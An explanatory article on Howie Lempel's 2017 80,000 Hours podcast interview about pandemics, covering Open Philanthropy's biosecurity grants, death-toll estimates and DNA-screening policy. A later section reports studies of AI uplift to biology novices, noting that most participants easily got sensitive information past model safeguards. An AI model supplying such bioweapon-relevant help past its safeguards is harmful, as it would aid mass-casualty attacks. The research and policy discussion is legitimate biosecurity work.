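# Howie Lempel's 2017 80,000 Hours Podcast interview on pandemics and biosecurity

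## How Lempel came to study pandemics, 2013 to 2017

The fourth episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, released on 23 August 2017, is an interview about pandemics. Rob Wiblin, the organisation's director of research, interviewed Howie Lempel, who had until recently been a programme officer at the foundation Open Philanthropy. They talked for two and a half hours, longer than any earlier episode. On the website, which also has the full transcript, the title of Wiblin and Lempel (2017) begins *Howie Lempel on why we aren't worried enough about the next pandemic*. In podcast feeds, the title is *Howie Lempel on pandemics that kill hundreds of millions and how to stop them*. According to the timed index in the show notes, the first 23 minutes cover Lempel's old job, the next hour and three quarters cover the risks and the world's defences, and most of the rest covers what listeners might study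 and where they might work.

Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave away their money mainly through Open Philanthropy. Wiblin put their expected lifetime giving at about $8 billion. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and became independent in June 2017, two months before the episode. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

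80,000 Hours gives free career advice to talented young people who want their work to do good. Wiblin said in his introduction that its biggest donor was Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support* records one grant of $1,125,000 in March 2017. Wiblin also said he thought 80,000 Hours had copied Open Philanthropy's framework for comparing problems, and that it had relied on the foundation's research in drawing up its own list. Host and guest agree that pandemics deserve far more attention than they get, but these ties mean their views are not independent.

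Lempel's field was biosecurity, the work of preventing and withstanding biological harm, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. He divided pandemics into natural ones and those that people cause through a weapon or a laboratory accident. Engineered pandemics are the human-caused ones that come from a pathogen (a disease-causing organism) that people have modified or built. A natural virus that escaped from a laboratory freezer could start a human-caused pandemic, but not an engineered one. Lempel cared most about global catastrophic biological risk, the risk of a biological event bad enough to damage civilisation's long-run course. Open Philanthropy's rough test for such an event was hundreds of millions of deaths in a short time.

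### How Open Philanthropy chose its causes

Open Philanthropy's staff started with a long list of causes and three tests for choosing among them. Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection* sets out these tests. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little others, especially other large donors, already do about it. Tractability is whether there are clear ways for a funder's money to bring progress.

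Staff first gave each promising cause a shallow investigation. They did some background reading and spoke with a few experts (Lempel recalled two or three) to learn what the problem was, who was working on it and what more anyone could do. If the cause still looked good, they began a medium-depth investigation, with many more conversations, a proper review of the academic literature and sometimes a small grant made mainly to learn from. They then decided tentatively whether the field had enough good grants to justify hiring a specialist. If it did, the foundation looked for one, and it was prepared to stay out of the field if it could not find the right person.

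Biosecurity went through the shallow stage in 2013. For the review, Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity*, staff spoke to four people between July and October of that year:

- Michael Osterholm, director of an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota
- Tom Inglesby, head of the Center for Health Security, a think tank then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center
- Paula Olsiewski, a programme director at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which had funded biosecurity until 2010
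- Jennifer Olsen, who managed pandemic work at the Skoll Global Threats Fund

They knew of no systematic estimate of the size of any of the risks. They guessed that natural pandemics were probably the largest current threat and that new biotechnology could bring greater ones in the medium or long term. They expected that making a dangerous pathogen would require less training as the tools improved, and they thought it at least conceivable that research could produce something much worse than anything that had evolved.

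Staff described their own work as "rather cursory", which seems fair. All four interviewees worked in the field or for a foundation that had funded such work, and people who spend their careers on a threat are less likely than most to call it overrated. These limits hardly mattered for deciding whether to investigate further. But Lempel's central position in 2017, that natural pandemics are more likely soon and human-caused ones are the bigger worry in the long run, dates from 2013, when it began as a guess after four conversations.

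By June 2014 Alexander Berger, one of the staff who had been investigating causes, had ranked biosecurity first among the catastrophic risks he would pick for the foundation, ahead of solar geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and artificial intelligence. Part of his case, in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, was that if humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. Since humans are still here, the natural background risk is probably lower than that, whereas biotechnology is only decades old and has no comparable record. Berger granted that this reasoning is suspect, because only a species that survived can do the calculation. The argument also covers only extinction. A plague that killed a third of a continent would not affect the calculation, so it gives little reassurance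 about natural pandemics on the scale the foundation had in mind.

Biosecurity appealed to Berger because it combined a credible present danger with a more speculative future one in a single programme. He did not yet know what a donor should pay for. He also expected catastrophic risks in general to do badly on tractability, because humanity has little practice with them and a funder would struggle to tell whether a grant had helped. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, the foundation now gives more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which turned out to be hard to judge in advance.

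### Lempel takes over

Before joining Open Philanthropy, Lempel studied at Yale Law School and worked for the Brookings Institution and for criminal justice reform groups. He started at the foundation as a generalist, quickly reviewing different causes, and took charge of biosecurity only after the 2013 review. In October 2014, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, reported in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (Karnofsky, 2014) that Lempel, who had been writing about the Pew Charitable Trusts, was moving to lead the work on global catastrophic risks. Karnofsky assigned him deeper studies of biosecurity and geoengineering as his main task, along with several shallower studies.

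Lempel did much of the work by telephone. He would read until he knew which open questions the foundation's decision to enter a field depended on, work out who could answer them, and call those people. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gigi Kwik Gronvall* (2014) records one such interview, from 6 October 2014. Lempel and a colleague, Nick Beckstead, asked Gronvall, of the Center for Health Security, about dual-use research, which is legitimate science that could also be used to cause harm. The main worry at the time was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it.

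Gronvall told them that US rules covered a small number of pathogens that the government already regulated thoroughly. She was probably most worried about researchers whose work nobody would recognise as dangerous. Companies that made DNA to order had no duty to screen their customers. She thought it would be easier to improve safety protocols than to stop risky experiments, and suggested that foundations might teach security to people doing biology outside institutions. The notes end with a list of five more people to call.

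Much of this reappears in the 2017 interview. Lempel told Wiblin that controls based on lists of named pathogens stop working once people can create organisms that aren't on any list, and he returned several times to the need for a culture of safety among amateur biologists.

Early in 2015 the foundation made biosecurity its top priority among catastrophic risks. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* explains that staff thought nothing else on their list, except possibly artificial intelligence, was more likely to cause massive global disruption, and they were fairly convinced that useful preparation was possible. They also thought the subject was too complex for a generalist. Governments already spent a great deal on it, so a donor had to find the gaps. A grant might address the next natural outbreak or the misuse of biotechnology much later, and comparing the two took expertise.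 Recipients might range from companies to intergovernmental bodies.

The search for a specialist went slowly. By September, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) acknowledged that staff had spent too much time on a $1.2 million grant for AI risk research and too little on finding a biosecurity expert. Open Philanthropy's advertisement, *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, asked for a recognised authority, ideally with ten years' experience, a medical or other relevant postgraduate degree and extensive connections, who would begin by giving away $10 million to $15 million a year. Lempel seems to have lacked these qualifications.

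The job went to Jaime Yassif. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that the foundation's candidate had accepted. Open Philanthropy's *New Team Members* reports that she had advised the US Department of Defense on science and technology policy and had worked on the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to help countries detect and contain outbreaks. Yassif went on to recommend and manage $40 million in biosecurity grants, according to *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*, an announcement by her later employer, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. That is nearly fifty times the combined size of the two grants Lempel described to Wiblin, so measured by money, the search mattered more than anything he recommended himself.

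### Two early grants

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense was a bipartisan group of former senior American officials, chaired by Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, a former secretary of homeland security. Its members questioned experts at four meetings in Washington and then recommended changes to US policy. The meetings covered topics including disease surveillance (the routine collection of health data to spot unusual outbreaks), medical countermeasures (diagnostics, treatments and vaccines), arms control and quarantine.

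By early February 2015 the panel had raised about $125,000, all from the biodefence industry, towards a budget of about $570,000. It had postponed its third meeting because it was unsure of its funding. Open Philanthropy then arranged $300,000 through Good Ventures, which covered about two thirds of the shortfall. Staff guessed that without this money the panel would have cancelled its last two meetings and published a thinner report.

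They hoped for better US policy, and they also wanted to see how specialists would rank the priorities, which they did not feel able to do themselves. Lempel went to the first three meetings and came away with a good impression. The foundation still had doubts. A similar report in 2011 seemed to have changed little. The panel was also concerned with defending the United States, including against agents such as anthrax that do not pass from person to person, while Open Philanthropy cared most about catastrophes that could spread worldwide.

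In the interview Lempel called the first signs "incredibly successful". The panel had published its report, met Joe Biden, then vice president, and followed up with his staff. It had prompted several hearings in Congress, where a few members looked as if they might take up the cause. These signs show that the panel got attention, but one of the questions the foundation set itself when it made the grant was whether the government would carry out the recommendations. Lempel had nothing to report on that. He said nobody had expected policy to change at once and that he had not been there for all of the follow-up. He was also more or less assessing his own work. Still, the foundation was pleased enough to add $1.3 million, which Good Ventures describes as support through the end of 2017, partly to get the recommendations put into practice.

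The other grant went to iGEM, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, in which students do synthetic biology projects, combining pieces of DNA to give organisms new functions. Lempel's example was a bacterium that works as a drug test by reacting differently to pure and adulterated heroin. Open Philanthropy's *iGEM Synthetic Biology Safety and Security* (2016) puts the grant at $520,000 over three years, with $450,000 for a full-time safety officer and $70,000 for a workshop. The officer would check projects before teams handled anything potentially dangerous and advise them if concerns came up later.

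Staff saw uses beyond the competition, since the projects would show what synthetic biology could currently do and a government considering a new rule could test it on the teams first. Lempel, who had been in regular touch with iGEM's safety advisers for a year, emphasized the students, some of whom would become leading synthetic biologists. He wanted them to learn safe habits early, and he wanted to find out which kinds of training produce such habits. He told Wiblin that the students were not yet working with anything particularly dangerous, but his former colleagues at the foundation had justified the grant partly on the ground that they might be. The foundation's main reservation was that the competition might take up most of the new officer's time. Lempel said in 2017 that it was too early to judge the results.

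### "A novice trying to get to know the field"

A little more than half an hour into the recording, after discussing the death toll of the 1918 influenza and whether a pandemic could kill billions, Lempel noticed how often he was mentioning conversations with experts and told listeners that he was not one himself. He had no background in science or medicine and had spent "a year, year and a half" getting up to speed. He said he was giving his personal views, not those of Open Philanthropy or any particular expert, and added that the experts disagree a lot among themselves.

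In his introduction on the website, Wiblin says Lempel studied pandemic preparedness for "years", which is longer than Lempel's own figure. Lempel's figure fits the dates better, because he took up the subject in the autumn of 2014 and the foundation had its specialist in 2016.

The disclaimer matters most when Lempel discusses how a virus spreads, how quickly a vaccine might arrive or how hard it is to build a pathogen, because he is passing on what specialists told him, mostly without naming them. He speaks from experience about who works on pandemics, who pays them and what nobody funds, since he had spent his time investigating those subjects.

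## How many could die: natural and engineered pandemics compared

Lempel's argument starts from Open Philanthropy's threshold of hundreds of millions of deaths. He told Wiblin that global poverty had long been falling, most people's lives seemed to be improving, and the foundation wanted to protect that progress for present and future generations. So the staff looked for events that could undo it, considering climate change, nuclear conflict, asteroids, pandemics and new technologies, and used the death toll as a heuristic. They had little evidence for anything more exact, since the world recovered from the 1918 flu and both world wars, and none of them killed a billion people.

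The comparison depends on the death toll used as the threshold. Greg Lewis, a former public health doctor who studied biological risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set a higher one in his 2020 article for 80,000 Hours, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. He guessed that a disaster would begin to threaten civilisation if it killed about 10% of humanity, which in 2017 would have meant 750 million people. He added that his views on where the risk lies depend heavily on this guess. With a lower threshold, natural pandemics would account for more of the risk.

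### The death tolls

By Lempel's figures, the 1918 flu killed 3 to 5% of the world's population. The world had about 7.5 billion people in 2017, so the same share would have been 225 to 375 million deaths. That is above Open Philanthropy's threshold but well below Lewis's.

The sum assumes that a century of medicine made no difference. Lempel said the experts he had asked disagreed about whether a repeat would be as bad, because health care had improved but diseases could also travel faster. Lewis cites a model by the firm AIR Worldwide in which the 1918 virus strikes the modern world. In the model, the risk of death for each person who falls ill is 90% lower, and the total is in the tens of millions. This fits the range above, which falls to 22 to 38 million when reduced by 90%. The episode's show notes link to an article that puts the toll of a major avian flu outbreak at 62 million. If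 these estimates are about right, a repeat of the 1918 pandemic would be a terrible disaster but would not reach either threshold. Lewis, however, treats the AIR study as a single data point.

According to the show notes, the Black Death killed 30 to 60% of Europeans, "which would today be two to four billion globally". This applies the death rate of one badly hit continent to the whole world. Lewis puts the Black Death's toll at about 10% of the world's population, equivalent to 750 million people in 2017. When Wiblin brought up death rates of 50% in the interview, Lempel doubted that any pandemic had killed that share of the whole world, and Wiblin agreed that he had meant local figures. Lempel said that nothing ruled out a natural pandemic killing billions, but he didn't think it likely in the next hundred years.

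His own worst case came from a different disease. H5N1, a bird flu, had killed 40 to 50% of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. Lempel imagined a version as contagious as the 1918 flu, which he said had infected about half the world:

$$7.5 \text{ billion} \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.5 \text{ billion}$$

A death rate of 50% gives 1.9 billion deaths, the "quarter of the world population" that Lempel mentioned. Either figure exceeds both thresholds.

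This calculation assumes that half the world catches the virus. Open Philanthropy's 2013 review quotes an estimate that a third of the world caught the 1918 flu, and at that rate the toll falls to between 1 and 1.25 billion. It also applies the 40 to 50% death rate to everyone infected. That figure is a case fatality rate, the share of diagnosed people who die, and people with mild infections may never see a doctor. If many mild cases went uncounted, the true risk was lower. The calculation makes no allowance for vaccines, treatment or people staying at home. Finally, it assumes that the virus would stay just as deadly after changing enough to spread. On Lempel's figures, roughly 6 to 10% of people infected in 1918 died, so his hypothetical virus is four to eight times as lethal as the 1918 flu.

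### What the ferret experiments showed

Lempel took the idea from real research. To find out whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between people, scientists adapted it until it passed between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. Lempel placed this work "about a decade ago", but the best-known experiments were more recent. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam presented his in September 2011. According to Lewis, Fouchier called the decisive step "really, really stupid".

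The experiments support one part of the calculation, because they showed that a bird flu that rarely passes between people could be made to pass between mammals. But the virus spread among ferrets in a laboratory, which doesn't show that it could infect 3.75 billion people or how often it would kill them. Lempel acknowledged much of this. He said the virus might have been contagious only among ferrets, and that probably nobody had yet made anything that combined H5N1's death rate with the spread of the 1918 flu. The figure of 1.5 to 1.9 billion therefore describes what an accident might do if every uncertain step went badly, not a forecast of what these particular viruses would have done.

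### Why natural pandemics are likelier and engineered ones could be worse

Lempel expected any big outbreak in the next several years to be natural. There had been several natural pandemics in the previous century, most recently in 2009, and few known accidents or attacks. He thought a natural catastrophe would almost certainly come from a disease new to humans, probably one that had crossed over from animals. HIV, SARS, MERS and Zika had all emerged, as far as anyone knew, within about the last hundred years, and he cited them as evidence against the idea that humanity had, over thousands of years, already met most of the dangerous pathogens.

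In the long run, Lempel worried more about pandemics caused by people because he saw reason to expect that evolution limits how bad a natural pandemic can get. Killing its host gives a virus no evolutionary advantage, and a virus that killed all its hosts would die out with them. Somebody trying to cause deaths could ignore that limit and, for example, make a pathogen resistant to existing vaccines. Some recent outbreaks that he and Wiblin discussed fit this picture. Ebola killed about half the people who caught it but spread only through bodily fluids, while the 2009 flu spread too easily to contain but was far less deadly.

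Evolution makes a very contagious and very lethal natural disease less likely, but doesn't rule it out. H5N1 lives in birds, so it can persist no matter how many people it kills. European colonists brought a succession of diseases to the Americas, and Lewis reports that these probably did much to reduce Mexico's native population by about 80% during the sixteenth century.

Lewis agreed with Lempel's ranking but was more optimistic about natural pandemics. Air travel, crowded cities, climate change and huge numbers of farm animals raise the risk of a natural catastrophe, while better health, sanitation, vaccines and medical knowledge lower it. His "highly uncertain" view was that the danger had declined overall. In its current profile, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, 80,000 Hours guesses that natural pandemics are becoming more frequent but much less damaging.

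A 2008 survey on catastrophic risks, which Lewis reproduces, shows how the ranking can depend on the size of the disaster. These are the median estimates of the chance that the worst single pandemic of each kind before 2100 would reach a given size:

| Size of the disaster | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million deaths | 60% | 30% |
| At least 1 billion deaths | 5% | 10% |
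| Human extinction | 0.05% | 2% |

The respondents thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people and half as likely to kill a billion. That is very close to Lempel's position, but the numbers deserve little trust. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warned in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), published the same month as the episode, that they were subjective and that nobody had tested the respondents' judgement beforehand. The chance of extinction in the paper's rough models of accidents, terrorism and war was no more than 0.014% a century, less than a hundredth of the survey's figure for engineered pandemics. Lewis suspected that the models' estimates were too low.

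Later forecasts also vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which 80,000 Hours considers the best source, specialists and practised forecasters gave median estimates of roughly 1 to 3% for the chance that a biological event kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. They put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of people at 4 to 10%. Their median estimates for extinction ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. Nobody has shown that people can forecast accurately decades ahead, and the organisers had picked specialists who already worked on catastrophic risks. Lewis guessed that human-caused events had about a 1% chance or more of reaching his higher threshold this century, and that natural events had a lower chance.

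There is very little historical evidence that human-caused outbreaks could kill as many people as natural ones. Lewis told Lempel in April 2020 that accidents and attacks had killed far fewer people than most infectious diseases kill in any given year (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks*). An anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 killed about 60 people, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. The closest case to a human-caused pandemic may be a flu that appeared in 1977. It closely matched a strain from 1950, which is consistent with a vaccine trial that went wrong. Lewis admitted that his concern meant betting against the track record, and said this was why many experts in neighbouring fields were unconvinced. Berger had pointed out that the record is short, but anyone who expects a catastrophe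 from biotechnology still has to explain why the future would differ from the past.

### Who would want to do it

Lempel said that states have had the means to make biological weapons, but that a contagious one would spread back to their own people. He thought this was one of the main reasons no country had used smallpox or flu as a weapon, and he found it hard to imagine anyone for whom doing so would be rational. Wiblin suggested North Korea, which might use such a weapon for blackmail. Lempel's impression was that government programmes had mostly worked on non-contagious agents such as anthrax, which he thought were closer to chemical weapons.

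This seems too reassuring. The Soviet Union's secret programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height and, according to Lewis, allegedly produced plague, smallpox and anthrax on an industrial scale. During the Second World War, a Japanese army unit killed thousands in China with plague and cholera, according to 80,000 Hours. The danger to their own side may discourage states from using contagious weapons, but it did not stop governments from making them. Lewis told Lempel and colleagues that a state might want a cheaper deterrent than nuclear weapons, misjudge its own interests, or lose control of a secret programme.

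Cults are different because some of them want mass death. Lempel's example was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group that tried and failed to develop biological weapons in the 1990s. In his view, weaponising a disease had so far required a government's resources, and it is difficult to recruit enough people to a plan for killing everyone. He worried that a few individuals might one day be able to do the work, needing only "some amount of background" and not necessarily a doctorate. The rarity of would-be mass killers would then offer much less protection. He stressed that making a biological weapon was still incredibly hard in 2017 and might remain so.

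Lewis doubted that lone amateurs would be the first to reach this point. At first, only the most capable groups can use a new way of causing harm, and each of them is more dangerous than an individual. As the technique gets easier, less skilled people account for a growing share of the risk. If he is right, governments and well-funded groups are the main concern early on, and individuals become a concern later. He also leaned towards seeing deliberate attacks as a greater concern than accidents. He noted that accidents cause far more road deaths, but drivers who mean to kill cause many of the worst single incidents. This comparison is very loose evidence, as he acknowledged.

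### Has AI lowered the skill barrier?

Lempel expected synthetic biology to become easier as it came to resemble standardised engineering. Much of the recent testing of that idea has looked at the help AI models can give. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That test did not measure whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory results.

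Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI companies' safety filters were off. The participants worked without guidance in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025, on tasks that model the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

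Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), though chance could explain the gap. AI users also tended to get further before stalling. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.6). People who used the models more did no better, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

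This is the best evidence available on beginners, and it counts against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025 but cannot exclude a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the tasks, so completing them falls far short of making a weapon. It is also uncomfortable that more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a skill the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

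AI helps much more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI-assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were not getting as much help as the models could give. About 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

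Together, the two studies suggest that by mid-2025 AI had done much more to supply knowledge than practical skill. Automation could narrow that gap. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, reports that leading models match or exceed experts on multi-step biology tasks, and that one of OpenAI's smaller models successfully ran a DNA assembly on a laboratory robot.

The companies' own trials are smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In one of them, Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. An earlier Anthropic laboratory study, with eight people, found no benefit. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices planned on paper how to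 reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial was too small for statistical significance, and it compared Beam with another AI model, so it could not measure how much either model helps beyond what the internet provides.

Even so, the companies now treat the danger as real. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 as "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gives its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the same rating, which is below the top level, "Critical". The rating can be a precaution. When OpenAI applied it to ChatGPT agent, it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice that much. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as capable of helping to make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model was below the threshold for new ones, but said this was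 much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Lewis expected those actors to matter first. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. Lempel also worried about people with some background. The Massachusetts trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of lab experience, and the models its participants used are now well over a year old.

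## Gaps in the world's defences, neglected remedies and careers

When Wiblin asked who responds to an outbreak, Lempel began with a single patient in a local hospital. They then traced the response up to the World Health Organization (WHO) and the governments that pay for emergency help, and Lempel saw causes of delay at every stage.

### One outbreak, from fever to vaccine

Most diagnostic tests check for only one pathogen, so a doctor treating a patient with a high fever has to guess the likely disease and test for that. Where malaria is common, the best practice is often to skip the test, give the patient malaria drugs and send them home. Lempel thought Ebola was in some ways the best case, because a doctor who has seen it before may recognise its later stages. A dangerous new flu could be mistaken for malaria or measles, and nobody might suspect anything until far more people than usual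 were turning up at the hospital.

By then it may be too late for contact tracing, in which health workers find everyone a patient has met and ask them to isolate or take preventive drugs. Tracing takes too many staff once an outbreak has grown. Wiblin credited diligent contact tracing with containing SARS in 2003. Lempel agreed that Singapore and Hong Kong had shown what a good system could do, but pointed out that SARS was much less contagious than the worst kinds of flu.

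If a doctor does recognise an outbreak, the news should go to the national health ministry and then to WHO, under binding rules called the International Health Regulations. The regulations also oblige countries to maintain the systems needed to spot outbreaks. Lempel said that very few countries fully complied. The systems are expensive, and a poor country may lose far more people to everyday diseases than to anything likely to spread abroad. A government that finds an outbreak also has a reason to keep quiet, since an announcement can bring boycotts, closed borders and stigma for its citizens.

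WHO could publicise the outbreak, advise the ministry and try to coordinate help, but its outbreak team had very few people. A rich country would mostly cope alone, but a poor one would need outside help, often first from charities such as Doctors Without Borders that already had staff there. Each foreign government would decide separately what to send. Wiblin suggested that they would hold back, possibly for weeks or months, in the hope that somebody else would pay, and Lempel agreed.

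During an outbreak, scientists would need samples of the pathogen to start work on a vaccine, while countries would still be negotiating over who owned the genetic data and any vaccine that came from it. Lempel guessed that it would take a few months to develop a vaccine and a few more to make enough of it, although decades of effort had produced none for HIV. Wiblin thought people might skimp on safety tests if the disease was bad enough. Lempel replied that many countries had no legal procedure for doing so, and that if an early vaccine hurt people, the public might refuse a better one later.

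Most of this account comes from the West African Ebola epidemic, which struck countries with very weak health systems. The epidemic is good evidence of what happens when a poor country needs help, but weaker evidence of how a rich country would cope with an airborne disease.

### Many agencies and no one in charge

Lempel credited the United States with providing a large share of the world's spending on outbreaks and having well-equipped hospitals. His main complaint was that nobody was accountable for the whole response. It would involve the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the rest of the health department, the National Institutes of Health, state and local officials and the White House, which had appointed a special coordinator for Ebola. Law enforcement would join in if anyone suspected an attack. The military had the planes, mobile hospitals and many of the experts on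 biological weapons, but health and defence officials did not communicate well. Local hospitals had panicked over Ebola because nurses did not know which protective equipment to wear.

He also thought that politicians tend to prepare for the previous crisis. Every year Congress asks the health department how many lives its research has saved. A vaccine against an unlikely but terrible disease saves no lives until there is an outbreak, so officials have good reason to work on more common diseases.

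Lempel's most vivid example, Zika, shows how slowly lawmakers fund a new emergency more than it shows them preparing for an old one. The CDC spent months begging for money to fight Zika, while Congress asked why the agency could not use what was left from Ebola. Lempel added that lawmakers might move faster against a deadlier disease.

Open Philanthropy's 2013 review cites a 2011 report by the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center, which gave the United States an F on five of seven criteria for handling a global biological crisis. Lempel referred listeners to the Blue Ribbon panel's report, which his grant had helped pay for, for a list of improvements.

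### How a field with billions can be neglected

In 2012 the US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity. Only $478 million of that, or 8.6%, went to programmes solely for biosecurity. The rest paid for work that also had other purposes, such as general scientific research and disaster planning. Private funding was tiny by comparison. The Sloan Foundation spent $44 million between 2000 and 2010 and then left the field. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations also left. Open Philanthropy could find only one foundation with a dedicated programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which spent about $1.5 million in 2011.

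Lempel's argument was that these budgets leave two things out. General public health spending helps in a pandemic, but someone who cared only about the very worst ones would spend the money differently. And governments can't easily pay people to criticise them. In nuclear security, groups such as Ploughshares and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) made a fuss when officials neglected the subject, and Lempel saw much less of this in biosecurity. A fairly small donor could therefore influence how a government used a much larger sum. (The contrast between the fields was not quite so sharp, since NTI had itself led a project to connect disease surveillance networks.)

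Budgets have grown since then. 80,000 Hours puts US biodefence spending at $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026. The 2012 figure covers only civilian programmes and the newer figures may cover more, so spending may not have risen fivefold. 80,000 Hours also cites an estimate of about $130 billion for worldwide spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks.

How neglected the worst cases are depends on how much the general work reduces their risk. Greg Lewis once estimated that the world spends the equivalent of about $1 billion a year on reducing global catastrophic biological risk, after adjusting for how useful each kind of work is. Most of that came from programmes with other aims. If both estimates are roughly right, less than 1% of the money counts towards the catastrophes that worried Lempel. But the adjustment is a matter of judgement, and someone who expected ordinary clinics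 and laboratories to provide most of the response to a catastrophe would get a much higher figure.

### Prevention: DNA orders and risky experiments

Lempel sorted his remedies into prevention, detection and response. For prevention, he was most interested in policies for a world where biotechnology had advanced quickly. The companies that make DNA to order had agreed to screen requests for dangerous sequences, but Lempel said nobody knew much about how accurate the screening was or whether every firm did it, especially outside the United States. He also wanted rules for desktop machines that might one day let people make a virus without ordering the DNA.

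Screening is hard to design. A company that looks only for known pathogens will miss new ones, but a public list of forbidden features could serve as a recipe, or help a customer order something the rules narrowly fail to cover. Lempel recommended an earlier report on these questions from the "Veterinary Institute", which is probably a mistranscription of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre.

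The US government first issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* limited where federally funded life scientists could buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. President Trump revoked the order behind this framework in January 2025, and in May he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff complained in a letter (2026) that it was still unclear whether they had done so.

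A new U.S. DNA screening policy, which Newsroom America listed among the technology news on 23 November 2026, covers federally funded science. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI argues that Congress should pass a law to cover the rest. This gap matters because someone planning an attack is unlikely to be using federal funding.

Lempel thought that screening would need international agreements. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes a possible shortcut in which foreign firms adopt screening for commercial reasons, because only companies that screen can sell to American customers. Lempel's doubts about coverage still seem justified. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by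 2030. They also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through.

Lempel was wary of banning broadly useful technology. Machines that could make a virus might also let a hospital print a vaccine from an emailed sequence, and he expected that somebody would develop them despite a ban, perhaps in secret. But he said that gain-of-function researchers who wanted to create a pathogen with pandemic potential should have to clear "a pretty high barrier" by showing a good enough chance of a benefit.

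In July 2026 the Trump administration went further and ended federal support for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the policy's planned start date. According to Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), seven kinds of work lose all federal funding. They include experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily and the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu. For now, the policy doesn't cover privately funded research.

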